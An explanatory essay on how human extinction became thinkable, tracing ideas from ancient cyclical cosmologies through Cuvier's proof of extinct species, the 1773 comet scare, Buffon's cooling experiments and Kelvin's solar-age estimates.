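# How human extinction became thinkable, and what that history implies for arguments about AI risk

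## What human extinction means and how it differs from the end of the world

Human extinction is the disappearance of the human species. Researchers now discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence as possible causes. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. People have predicted the end of the world for far longer. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) suggests that the first story ever written down may have been the Mesopotamian tale of a flood that killed nearly everybody. But the two main historians of the subject agree that the idea that humanity could disappear forever while the universe continues is at most about three centuries old.

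An apocalypse is an end of the world that has a meaning or purpose and leads to judgement, renewal or an afterlife. The Christian Last Judgement is the standard example, and "doom" itself once meant judgement. In an interview for the FUTURES Podcast, *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan calls apocalypse "the sense of an ending" and extinction "the ending of sense". His *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) finds no ancient mythology in which the physical universe continues after humans have gone, or in which the end is meaningless.

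Permanent extinction means that humanity disappears and never returns. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) comes very close to depicting this, with a plague late in the twenty-first century that leaves a single survivor while the rest of nature goes on. Temporary extinction means that humanity disappears and later re-emerges, as the Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought it did after every great flood. Torres calls these the "strong" and "weak" senses of extinction in Salon's *We’re all gonna die!*.

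A collapse of civilisation is less severe than extinction because people survive the fall of their institutions. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels describe a galactic collapse and recovery. Pictures of ruined cities also show collapse, however final they look. Moynihan observed on the FUTURES Podcast that ruins imply someone who sees them later, so history has not stopped. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what it could have become. Extinction is one kind. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes and their likelihood, also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers and some dystopias as existential catastrophes.

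People also define "human" in different ways. Most mean *Homo sapiens*, but Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many futurists also count any successors we might have, including entirely non-biological ones. Under this broader definition, our species could vanish without human extinction occurring. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* follows a line of descendants across two billion years, and *Homo sapiens* dies out early in that period. Its disappearance counts as human extinction only under the narrower definition.

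### Ancient cycles and the Last Judgement

Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, came closer to the modern idea of human extinction than most people did for the next two thousand years. He knew that people had found fossil sea creatures on Malta and Paros, well above the water. On Torres's reading in Salon, he inferred from this that the Earth alternates between dry phases, when life flourishes, and wet phases, when floods destroy all human beings, and that this cycle has no beginning or end. The floods have a physical cause and are not a divine judgment, so the word "apocalypse" fits them poorly. They fall short of permanent extinction only because humans always come back, which allowed Xenophanes to hold both that we are certain to die out and that we are indestructible.

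Torres puts Empedocles and the Stoics in the same family. The Stoics taught that fire periodically consumes the whole cosmos, which then forms again with people in it. The length of the gap doesn't affect the classification, because humanity returns even if it takes a billion years. A modern biologist might object that people who appear after the fire are a different species that happens to look the same, since they don't descend from the people before it. That objection depends on thinking of a species as a single historical lineage. The ancient cycles make sense only if humanity is instead a kind of thing that nature can produce any number of times.

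The Roman poet Lucretius is a harder case, because he was a materialist and wrote that the world is ageing and will one day fall apart. Moynihan disagrees with readers who have taken Lucretius for an early believer in extinction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he cites other lines of the same poem, in which Lucretius denies that anything in creation is the only one of its kind and infers that other worlds must have peoples of their own. If so, a kind that died out in one world would survive in others. Moynihan calls the underlying assumption the principle of plenitude, the old belief that every possible kind of thing comes to exist and none is lost for good.

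Christianity gave time a direction, so humanity could no longer count on an endless cycle to restore it. But according to Torres's Salon essay, the rise of Christianity also made even temporary extinction close to unthinkable, for two reasons. First, each human being has an immortal soul, so if humanity is just the sum of all humans, humanity is immortal too. Second, God's plan requires people. The righteous often suffer in this world and the wicked often prosper, so there must be people to reward and punish in a final settling of accounts. At the Last Judgement, the world as we know it ends, but people continue to exist, the saved in heaven and the damned in hell.

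### Four senses of "thinkable"

Torres says that asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. This is one of at least four ways an idea can be unthinkable, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion about the history.

An event is conceivable if its description contains no contradiction. Moynihan argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this idea of possibility was missing for a long time. Aristotle and most of those who followed him treated the possible as whatever sometimes happens. On this view, because humans exist now, they must exist again after any absence, however long, so a permanent absence is impossible. Late medieval theologians objected that this reasoning seemed to limit God's freedom to have made the world otherwise. They redefined the possible as whatever is logically coherent,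 whether or not it ever occurs. William of Ockham and others could then describe a world without any human minds, while remaining sure that God would never create one.

So extinction can be conceivable without being physically possible, which would require some process in nature that could cause it. Torres compares this to unicorns: nothing in biology forbids a horse with a horn, but nobody expects to find one. Someone might likewise accept that no law guarantees humanity's survival and yet see nothing in the world that could end it.

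Extinction might also be inevitable in the long run. Many people in the nineteenth century concluded this from the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that usable energy always runs down, though they expected extinction to be tens of millions of years away. Or extinction might be possible within a lifetime, as it seemed to be once there were hydrogen bombs. Neither of these implies the other, since the death of the Sun was certain but remote, whereas a nuclear war could come tomorrow or never. Xenophanes also thought extinction was inevitable, but he didn't think it would be permanent.

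### When did extinction become thinkable?

Moynihan places the discovery in the Enlightenment. He told the FUTURES Podcast that people have worried about natural disasters ending the species since about 1750, and about humans doing it themselves since about 1900, with rare earlier exceptions. He considers the fundamental change to be moral. Between roughly 1650 and 1800, thinkers came to see value as something people make through their dealings with one another, rather than as part of the structure of the universe, as their predecessors had. If nothing outside us secures what we care about, it ends when we disappear, so whether we could disappear becomes a serious question.

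In Moynihan's timeline, speculation about extinction as a natural event begins in the 1750s, although many of those who speculated trusted that humans would evolve again. In the 1770s the Baron d'Holbach, a French materialist, wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would irreversibly disappear with it. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet striking the Earth, and in 1778 the naturalist Buffon estimated from experiments how long the planet would stay habitable. Moynihan dates wider acceptance of the idea to after 1800, and he says that even then hardly anyone considered extinction pressing, though many found it plausible.

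*Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024), a book-length history, starts the story later and describes a series of "existential moods", meaning shifts in how vulnerable people believed humanity to be. The first came in the 1850s. Religious belief was weakening among the educated, which made permanent extinction conceivable, and at almost the same time the second law of thermodynamics supplied the first threat that scientists took seriously. The mood changed again in the mid-1950s, when American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive particles around the globe and people began to fear that a war could kill everyone.

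Views of natural disasters also changed between 1980 and 1990. For well over a century, geologists had held that such disasters are always local. In 1980 a team of scientists proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, citing a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, found at sites around the world. Palaeontologists asked where the crater was. Ten years later a graduate student identified a crater of the right age under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and resistance to the idea collapsed. By 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison was writing that a large comet might appear at any time and that its impact could end the human species. Torres's last shift, around 2000, brought the present expectation that this century will be more dangerous than the last. Beard and Torres see the study of existential risk emerging as a field at about the same time.

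Awareness of danger did not grow steadily, as in the case of asteroids. In 1773, Lalande treated a cosmic collision as something that could be calculated. But according to both Moynihan and Torres, from the 1830s respectable scientists no longer considered worldwide natural catastrophes, and for about 150 years the experts were more reassuring than the facts warranted.

Neither historian sorts the evidence by the four senses, but their dates fall out roughly like this:

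| Sense of "thinkable" | Moynihan | Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable without contradiction | Around 1300, in the logic of theologians | Nineteenth century, as educated people left Christianity |
| Physically possible, with no return | 1750s to 1770s for a few writers, after 1800 for many | 1850s |
| Inevitable in the long run | 1778, with Buffon's estimate for the Earth | 1850s, with the second law |
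| Possible within a lifetime | About 1950 | Mid-1950s for weapons, 1980 to 1990 for asteroids |

There is little dispute about when people began to think extinction could happen within a lifetime. Moynihan and Torres differ by about eighty years on when people came to see extinction as physically possible, mostly because the two historians count different things. Moynihan looks for the first people to state an idea, while Torres asks when it had scientific backing and a wide following. Torres knows that earlier writers imagined comets, plagues and the Moon falling on the Earth, but sets these aside in the Salon essay because few people took them seriously. Moynihan concedes that belief in humanity's return outlasted the eighteenth century. If both used the same standard, their dates would be perhaps fifty years apart.

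Some disagreement remains about when the idea first appeared. Torres writes that permanent extinction did not appear in Western thought until the nineteenth century, but d'Holbach's remark is a clear counterexample if Moynihan reports it correctly. Beard and Torres also find naturalistic extinction in poems and novels from the early 1800s, decades before the second law of thermodynamics. The idea therefore seems to predate the 1850s, though that decade still seems defensible as the date when educated opinion changed.

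They also disagree about what had kept people from the modern view. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that losing one's religion may be necessary for that view but cannot be enough, since Lucretius rejected providence and still did not reach it. Torres gives Christianity a larger role, though the two positions have moved closer. In the article on health care ethics, Torres names two obstacles, Christianity and the Great Chain of Being, a model of reality in which God's perfection guarantees that no link can go missing. The chain plays much the same role as Moynihan's plenitude, and Torres dates its collapse to the early 1800s, after the French naturalist Georges Cuvier showed that species had died out. D'Holbach's example does not settle the disagreement, because he was an atheist who had also given up plenitude, at least for humans.

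In *X-Risk*, Moynihan dates concern about human extinction to the Enlightenment. He presents it as a thoroughly modern idea and denies that it is a secular version of religious prophecy. *Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objects that he turns this history into a triumph of reason and shares the techno-optimism of the space tycoons he criticises. One can accept that criticism and still accept his chronology, but it is a fair warning about the word "discovery", which suggests that later thinkers understood more than earlier ones.

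Any such dating is provisional, because most human thoughts left no record. Moynihan borrows palaeontology's rule of never assuming that the oldest known fossil was the first of its kind. He thinks new finds wouldn't change the overall history, but a text from 300 BC that discussed humanity's future with the insight of a present-day specialist would shake his view.

Both histories also rest mainly on European and North American texts. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that he kept to the Western tradition partly because he lacked secondary scholarship in languages he could read. In a first look at other traditions, he found hints of plenitude in the Bhagavad Gita. Aztec cosmology may be an exception, because the Aztecs believed that they lived under the fifth and final sun, and some scholars hold that they expected no further universe after it. But the Aztecs also believed that the cosmos depended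 on human sacrifice to the gods, whereas in the modern idea the universe continues without people. Moynihan has not found all the elements of the modern idea together in any earlier tradition, but he has thoroughly searched only the Western one.

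## How naturalists came to accept that a species can disappear forever

In 1700 very few European naturalists believed that any species had ever died out. By 1800 Georges Cuvier alone had identified 23 extinct species, by Thomas Moynihan's count. Medieval scholars had taken fossils for jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals, according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview. Once naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of organisms, they had to explain why so many matched no known species. The English naturalist John Ray supposed that the missing creatures still lived in some unexplored region. In the 1680s Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley proposed instead that geological upheavals had destroyed them, but few people accepted this explanation.

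The principle of plenitude, which combines two beliefs, made Ray's answer the natural one. The first is that nature always contains every possible kind of creature, arranged in an unbroken chain, so a lost species would leave a gap. The second is that whatever perishes comes back later or lives on in another world. Fossils of vanished animals are evidence against only the first belief, and many people who gave up the unbroken chain still expected lost things to return.

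In an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus, Moynihan describes how this second belief reassured people. By Galileo's time, educated people accepted that whole planetary systems could be destroyed, but they were sure that humans would exist or evolve elsewhere, and some philosophers concluded that there was no need to worry about threats to the Earth. Even Immanuel Kant wrote that he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. Enlightenment thinkers objected that an empty planet seems a "waste" only to someone who values inhabitants, and that valuing them is not evidence that they exist.

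### Jefferson's mammoth

In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), Thomas Jefferson listed the mammoth among American animals and reported a Native American tradition that it still lived in the north of the continent. He expected readers to ask why he included a creature known only from bones, and answered that nobody could name a case of nature letting a species die out, or "having formed any link in her great work so weak as to be broken". He compared adding the tradition to this argument to adding a candle's light to the midday sun. He also had a patriotic reason to want the mammoth alive, because French naturalists had claimed that animals degenerated in America.

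Jefferson's letters, collected in Monticello's *Species Extinction*, show a second argument against extinction that doesn't depend on the chain of being. In 1796 he wrote about the megalonyx, a large clawed animal whose bones had turned up in western Virginia. He argued that nobody had seen a species annihilated in the parts of nature that people can observe, so it probably didn't happen in the parts they can't. The reasoning was fair, but his sample was poor, because naturalists had kept careful records for a few centuries at most and hardly any had been looking for losses.

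Jefferson's *Memoir on the Megalonyx*, published in 1799, extends the first argument. If one link could be lost, others could follow until the whole system of nature had vanished piece by piece. Jefferson thought this was absurd and concluded that no link is ever lost. In 1803 he hedged a little, instructing the explorer Meriwether Lewis to look out for the remains of any animal "deemed rare or extinct". Lewis found no living mammoths on his journey across the continent.

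By 1823 Jefferson had given up his belief in an unbroken chain, and he told John Adams that certain animals had become extinct. He still believed that nature repairs itself, and he used his old argument to reach a new conclusion. He reasoned that extinctions, if nothing counteracted them, would continue until only "a shapeless chaos" remained. Since the world was still full of life, some power must be restoring what was lost. National Geographic's *Thomas Jefferson’s All-American incognitum* points out that this gives the guiding intelligence a more active part than it had before.

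### Cuvier's elephants

Cuvier was 26 and had been in Paris for about a year when he began studying the bones of huge animals found across Siberia, Europe and North America. Most naturalists took them for elephants and rhinoceroses, which now live only in the tropics of the Old World, so they had to explain why the bones were so far north. Some thought that a great flood had carried the carcasses there. Others suggested that armies had brought elephants with them, as Hannibal did, but this became less convincing as more bones were found. Buffon held that the Earth was cooling, which had driven the elephants towards the equator. Siberians attributed the bones to a burrowing animal like a giant mole.

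Cuvier read his *Mémoire sur les espèces d’éléphans vivantes et fossiles* on 21 January 1796 and again at a public session on 4 April, according to a bibliographical entry on the paper. The historian Rudwick, in *Georges Cuvier, Fossil Bones, and Geological Catastrophes*, translates the summary Cuvier published that year.

Cuvier started with living elephants. Naturalists had always treated them as one species, although some have molars with a lozenge pattern on the crown and others have molars with wavy ribbons. The Dutch ruler's natural history collection, which France had just seized in war, contained a skull of each type, one from the Cape of Good Hope and one from Ceylon. The skulls differed in profile and in all their proportions. Cuvier judged that they differed more than those of a horse and an ass, and concluded that African and Asian elephants are separate species. The comparison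 also gave him a standard for how much bones must differ to indicate separate species.

He then applied it to the fossils. The mammoth's teeth and jaws matched neither living elephant, and those of the "Ohio animal", which he later named the mastodon, differed even more. Cuvier thought both animals differed from elephants at least as much as a dog differs from a jackal or a hyena. Dogs tolerate cold climates and jackals and hyenas don't, so the mammoth might also have been native to the north. In that case, no flood, army or cooling planet was needed to explain how its bones got there.

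Cuvier observed that nobody had found any living trace of these animals. He listed other fossils without a living counterpart: the Siberian rhinoceros, bears from caves in Bavaria, a giant "crocodile" from Maastricht, and a twelve-foot clawed beast from South America that he called the megatherium. According to Rudwick's summary, Cuvier claimed that such creatures could not plausibly be alive anywhere on Earth.

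This is persuasive because the animals were so large. A fossil shell that matches no known shellfish may mean only that nobody has searched the right stretch of seabed, but hunters and settlers are very unlikely to keep missing a land animal as big as an elephant, especially if its bones are found on three continents. Each further case also made Ray's explanation harder to believe, because the unexplored regions had to hide one more giant species. Cuvier did overreach at first by saying in his lecture that fossil sea animals also differ from all living ones, but he left this out of the printed version, probably because experts on shells told him of exact matches.

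Another possible explanation was that the fossil species had turned into the living ones, in which case they had not died out. Scholars in Paris were already discussing this idea when Cuvier argued against it in the full version of his paper, published in 1799. If climate could reshape a whole skeleton and the texture of the teeth, he wrote, all four-footed animals might come from a single species, and natural history would have nothing stable left to study. This objection is about the theory's consequences and gives no reason to think the theory false. From 1800 its main defender was Cuvier's colleague Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who doubted that species die out at all, except perhaps some large animals that humans had killed off. Lamarck was right that species change, but the mammoth was a cousin of the living elephants, and its own branch ended without descendants.

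According to Rudwick, others had suspected that the mammoth was a distinct species, but Cuvier was the first with both the specimens and the skill to show it convincingly. This is more careful than the bibliographical entry, which calls Cuvier's paper the first scientific proof of extinct species. Cuvier had much less evidence for his wider conclusion that a whole world had existed before humans and that some catastrophe had destroyed it, and he gave no detailed argument that the event was sudden. The 1799 version adds that the creatures alive today may also be destroyed and replaced one day.

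### Whether humans would come back

Even in his addition, Cuvier imagined that lost species would be replaced. To see human extinction as permanent, people also had to give up the belief, still common in the 1750s, that nature would produce humans again. The extinction of the mammoth did little to settle whether it would.

D'Holbach reached the modern conclusion in the 1770s, about twenty years before Cuvier's paper. On Moynihan's account, he belonged to the first generation of writers to suggest that humans are specific to the Earth and depend on its particular conditions. If that is right, no other planet has humans, and destroying the Earth would destroy the only place they could come from. Unlike Cuvier's, this argument doesn't depend on fossils, but it covers only the loss of the whole planet. It doesn't rule out humans evolving a second time if they died out and the Earth survived.

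The idea that an extinct species might return persisted for a long time. In 1830 the geologist Charles Lyell suggested that if the climate of an earlier age returned, the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. In the 1890s the Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that a lineage never returns to exactly its earlier form, even if the old conditions do. Yet Moynihan reports that belief in the inevitable return of humanlike beings was still strong in 1918. Biologists began to insist only in the 1960s that such beings need not evolve on other planets.

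Meanwhile, novelists and poets had begun to describe the end of humanity. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805) was the first novel to do so. It is set on an exhausted Earth where people have become infertile. Adam returns to persuade the last fertile man to leave his wife, so that the world can end and the dead can rise. In the terms used earlier, this is an apocalypse. In Lord Byron's poem *Darkness* (1816), humanity and all other life die, and there is no resurrection.

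Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) separates the end of humanity from the end of the world, since its plague spares the rest of nature. Moynihan calls it the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe of this kind and summarises its lesson as "our end is not the end of the world". The Italian writer Giacomo Leopardi made the same point as a joke in dialogues from the 1820s, which Hear This Idea connects to the discovery of extinct species. In them, after humans have gone, the rivers are not tired of flowing and the Earth "doesn't feel that there is anything missing". These works show that by the 1820s a writer could present a world without people, and without any divine purpose behind their absence, and expect to be understood, though they don't prove that readers expected humanity to die out.

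### The comet scare of 1773

Astronomers had by then begun to ask how likely such an end might be. Joseph Lalande was well known in France as professor of astronomy at the Collège Royal and, according to MacTutor, as editor of the country's astronomical almanac. In 1773 he wrote a memoir on comets that can approach the Earth. He had worked out how the planets' gravity alters a comet's path and saw that it could shift an orbit enough to make a collision possible, though he knew the chance was extremely small.

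Lalande said that it was "possible" for a comet to strike the Earth or come too close one day, and Parisians took him to mean that a collision was likely and even imminent. He was due to read his memoir to the Academy of Sciences on 21 April but did not, and its title alone started the rumour that he had predicted the destruction of the Earth for 20 or 21 May. The memoir contained no such prediction. The historian Ampollini (2018) confirms the main facts, and an 1877 book gives the details in its chapter *Comets Which Have Approached Nearest to the Earth*.

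Accounts differ on how much Lalande was to blame for this. According to a biography quoted in the bookseller Biblio's listing for *Réflexions sur les Comètes qui peuvent approcher de la Terre*, he summarised the paper to the Academy without stressing how improbable a collision was. That is hard to reconcile with a session at which he read nothing, although he may have described the work on another occasion. *La fin du monde et les comètes*, a French book written shortly after a similar comet panic in 1857, agrees with the 1877 version that the mere announcement of a reading frightened people. In either case the public supplied the date, so the quiet passing of 21 May disproved the rumour but not Lalande's calculation.

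The alarm was serious enough for French scientists and writers to ask what had caused it. Ampollini thinks this may have been the first time they discussed how to explain small probabilities to the public. They noticed that astronomers understood "possible" and "not impossible" differently from everyone else. People also responded to how terrible the event would be, whatever its probability. Calculating the danger made it seem more real, even when the calculation showed that it was slight.

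Lalande's critics could fairly reply that a very small chance is nothing to fear. In 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied the complication: the chance of a collision is low in any one period, but it accumulates over long ones. Suppose the chance of a collision in a given year is *p*, the same every year, and that each year is independent of the rest. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one collision is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the results are:

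| Period | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% |
| 1 million years | 63% |
| 3 million years | 95% |

So Parisians had no reason to leave town in 1773, but comets are a serious concern for a species that hopes to last for millions of years. Laplace was still confident that civilisation would emerge again after a collision and repeat its course, so even a near-certain disaster seemed like a temporary setback.

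### How catastrophes fell out of science and came back

From the 1830s most geologists accepted Cuvier's conclusion that species had gone extinct but rejected the catastrophes he used to explain it. Lyell taught that researchers should explain the past by causes they can see at work today, such as erosion, earthquakes and slow changes of climate. On this view species die out one at a time, as their local conditions change, and no disaster ever strikes the whole globe at once. Lyell's rule was sensible in a field where people had been free to invoke a flood whenever they needed an explanation. But it gradually changed from a rule about which explanations to try first into a belief about what could happen. The timing was unlucky, because in the 1830s people also realised that the path of Biela's comet crossed Earth's orbit.

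The theory of evolution added to this confidence. Charles Darwin expected gradual change, and Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that Darwin and many other Victorians assumed a species as successful as ours would give way to improved descendants rather than die out without any. They worried more that humanity would degenerate. Around 1900 scientists began to discuss cosmic disasters again, but they considered them too improbable to matter because life had already lasted so long. They overlooked what researchers now call an observer selection effect: if such a disaster had killed everyone on a planet, nobody would be left there to observe how long life had lasted.

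The evidence that overturned the consensus came from the geologist Walter Alvarez's attempt to find out how long a thin layer of clay in Italy had taken to form. The clay lies at the point in the rocks where the dinosaurs disappear. Alvarez's father, Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, because meteorite dust brings this metal to the Earth at a slow and fairly steady rate. They and two chemists found about thirty times the normal level in Italy and well over a hundred times in Denmark, far more than a steady fall of dust could explain. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight for years. Plants would have died first, and then the animals that depended on them.

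The impact hypothesis identified a cause, which Cuvier had never done for his catastrophe. The impact had left a trace that anyone could look for in rocks of the same age elsewhere. The hypothesis also predicted a crater, and the one in Mexico fitted. In the 1990s NASA took on the job of tracking asteroids and comets that come near the Earth.

People could accept that an impact might end humanity without thinking one was likely soon. Hear This Idea reproduces the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid or comet has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That is a hundredth of the rate in the table above. If Ord's rate stayed constant, Laplace's sum would give a total chance of about 1% over a million years.

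## The cooling Earth, the dying Sun and the heat death of the universe

A hot body in cold surroundings is certain to cool, whereas extinction by asteroid is a matter of chance. In the 1770s Buffon used this cooling to estimate when life on Earth would end. He believed that a comet had knocked the Earth out of the Sun as molten matter and that the planet had been losing heat ever since. If he could find out how long hot bodies take to cool, he could work out the planet's age and how long it would stay habitable.

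As Poirier (2017) recounts in *About the age of the Earth*, Buffon heated ten wrought iron balls, from half an inch to five inches across, until they glowed white. He timed how long each took to cool until he could hold it for a second without burning himself, and until it felt no warmer than an unheated ball of the same size. He used his hands instead of a thermometer because he thought the senses were better at judging whether two things are equal. Both times rose in proportion to the ball's diameter, so he extrapolated to the diameter of the Earth and calculated that an Earth made of iron would take 96,670 years and 132 days to cool to room temperature. Further trials with glass, sandstone, limestone and marble, which cool faster than iron, helped lower a later estimate to 74,047 years.

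Buffon's small corrections for the warmth of the Sun and Moon raised this to 74,832 years, the basis for the age of 75,000 years in his *Époques de la nature*. The book is dated 1778, but according to the entry "Époques de la nature" in BRANCH, an online history of the period, it went on sale in 1779. Buffon expected life to end when the globe had cooled to a twenty-fifth of its present heat, 168,123 years after it formed and about 93,000 years after his own time.

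Most people then thought the Earth was some 6,000 years old, and Buffon had to make an apology of sorts to the theologians of the Sorbonne, according to Linda Hall Library's *Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon*. In his private manuscripts he put the age even higher, at 3,000,000 years (Darwin-L, *September 7 -- Today in the Historical Sciences*, 1993). Alsina Calvés (2009) describes a "conceptual mutation" from Buffon's early theory, in which the Earth goes through endless cycles, to one in which it cools irreversibly. Life that died out on a cooling Earth would have no second chance there, because the planet wouldn't warm up again.

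Buffon thought that friction, caused by the weight of the planets and comets circling the Sun, would keep it burning forever. But he also thought that the Earth's own heat was about fifty times what it receives from the Sun, and that sunlight alone therefore could not keep anything alive. In fact, heat from the interior supplies less than a thousandth of the warmth at the surface.

Buffon's arithmetic failed for a different reason. A small ball has nearly the same temperature all the way through. The heat it holds depends on its volume, which grows with the cube of the radius, and the heat escapes through its surface, which grows with the square, so the cooling time is proportional to the radius, as Buffon found. Poirier calculates that this holds only up to a radius of about 17 centimetres. In anything much larger, the outside cools long before the centre because heat has to travel out through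 the material, and the cooling time grows roughly with the square of the radius. Buffon's largest ball had a radius of 6.5 centimetres, and he applied the rule to the Earth, whose radius is a hundred million times larger. His measurements were good, but he could not have learned from them where the rule stopped working.

### Why usable energy runs out

Buffon's argument applied only to the Earth. In the 1850s, the study of steam engines gave physicists a reason to think that everything runs down. They had already accepted that energy is never created or destroyed, so it was puzzling that anything could run out.

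William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, argued in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852) that some ordinary processes permanently waste energy that could have done work. A steam engine gets work out of heat as the heat passes from a hot boiler to a cold condenser. If the two are equally hot, the engine stops, however much heat they contain. Likewise, a ship cannot run on the heat of the sea unless it has something colder to pass the heat to. Getting work from heat therefore requires a difference in temperature, and ordinary processes keep reducing such differences. Thomson listed friction, the conduction of heat and most absorption of light as processes that nobody can fully undo. He estimated that even in the best steam engines at least three quarters of the work spent on friction was wasted for good.

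Kelvin concluded that within a finite time the Earth must become unfit for human beings "as at present constituted". He hedged by saying that living things "probably" never reverse the loss, and by making an exception for operations that are impossible under the known laws of nature. Since he also held that only "Creative Power" can make or destroy energy, he seems to have been leaving room for God.

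BRANCH's *On a Universal Tendency in Nature* notes that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz took up the idea in 1854. In a public lecture at Königsberg, he applied it to the universe as a whole. Once all energy has turned into heat and the heat has spread evenly, no further change can happen. Later writers called this final state the heat death. Helmholtz told his audience that the forces that had buried earlier forms of life, such as water and volcanoes, were more likely to end humanity than the heat death was, and that we might have to make way for better creatures as the mammoth had made way for us.

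In 1865 Rudolf Clausius introduced a measure of this loss, which he named entropy. When heat Q enters a body at temperature T, measured from absolute zero, the body's entropy rises by Q/T. When the same heat leaves at that temperature, the entropy falls by Q/T. Suppose 1,000 joules flow from a body at 500 degrees above absolute zero to one at 250 degrees. The hot body loses 2 units of entropy and the cold one gains 4, so the total rises by 2. Heat flowing the other way would lower the total, and that never happens by itself. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Clausius concluded that the energy of the universe is constant and its entropy tends to a maximum.

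The second law of thermodynamics gives the direction of change but not its speed. It also leaves open whether a law about isolated systems applies to the universe as a whole. Kelvin doubted that it does. In 1862 he wrote that a finite universe would end in rest and death, but that nobody could conceive of a limit to the matter in the universe, so science pointed to endless activity.

The death of the Sun is a much smaller event than the heat death of the universe, though people often confuse the two. A species able to travel between stars could in principle move to another one when the Sun died, but the heat death would leave it nowhere to go. The predictions also rest on different evidence. The Sun's future depends on how much fuel it has, which Kelvin and Helmholtz could try to calculate.

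### How long can the Sun shine?

A Sun made of burning coal would last about 5,000 years at its present brightness, which is less than recorded history. Physicists therefore looked to gravity to explain its heat. A falling object gains speed, and when it hits something the motion turns into heat. On one theory, meteors falling into the Sun kept it hot. Helmholtz proposed instead that the Sun had formed from a vast cloud and was still slowly shrinking, producing heat as its own matter fell inward. By 1877, according to Croll's *Probable Origin and Age of the Sun*, scientists had generally abandoned the meteor theory for the contraction theory.

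The energy that gravity releases as a cloud shrinks to a ball of mass M and radius R is roughly GM²/R, where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. For the Sun this is about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules. Dividing by L, the energy the Sun gives off each second, gives GM²/(RL), or about 10¹⁵ seconds, which is about 31 million years. The exact answer depends on how tightly matter is packed towards the centre and how much of the heat stays inside, but no reasonable adjustment would raise it to a billion years.

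In *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* (1862), Kelvin reached similar figures. He put the Sun's original stock of heat at 10 million times its present yearly output, and thought 50 or 100 million times possible if the centre was very dense. He concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years and almost certainly not for 500 million. He added that people could not count on its light for many millions of years more, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

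These dates also mattered to biologists. Darwin had argued in 1859 that the erosion of the Weald, a district of southern England, had taken 300 million years, and natural selection needed time on that scale. Kelvin directly challenged this figure, as the journal article *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846–1862* describes. Their dispute was about the past, but the Sun had one stock of heat for its past and future, so a shorter past also implied a shorter future.

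The unknown source was nuclear fusion. In the Sun's core, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium, which weighs about 0.7% less than the hydrogen that went into it. The missing mass is released as energy, according to E = mc². Only the core is hot enough for fusion. If the Sun can fuse hydrogen amounting to a tenth of its total mass M, it will release 0.1 × 0.007 × Mc², or about 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ joules.

| Source of the Sun's heat | Energy available (joules) | Time at present output |
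|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 6 × 10³⁷ | 5,000 years |
| Gravitational contraction | 3.8 × 10⁴¹ | 31 million years |
| Fusion of hydrogen | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10 billion years |

### What Kelvin got wrong

Radioactivity, discovered in 1896, showed that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. It put the best nineteenth-century calculations of the Earth's age in question, as AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* describes. It also gave geologists a way to date rocks, because uranium decays into lead at a steady rate. In 1911 the British geologist Arthur Holmes used this method to date a rock to about 1.6 billion years, more than three times the limit that Kelvin had thought almost certain for the Sun's age. Some other source of energy had to be keeping the Sun hot. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the source was the conversion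 of hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the nuclear reactions.

Kelvin had also estimated the age of the Earth, which he treated as a solid ball cooling from the outside. The ground gets hotter with depth, and in such a ball this gradient flattens over time. If the ball starts at temperature T₀ and the gradient near the surface is now G, its age is (T₀/G)²/πκ, where κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin got between 24 and 400 million years. His mistake this time was to treat the interior as solid. Over very long periods it flows, carrying heat up to the crust and keeping the gradient steep. Many people still believe that he failed because he didn't know about the heat from radioactivity. Poirier, following work by Frank Richter in 1986, rejects this because conduction is so slow that extra heat deep inside would hardly have reached the surface.

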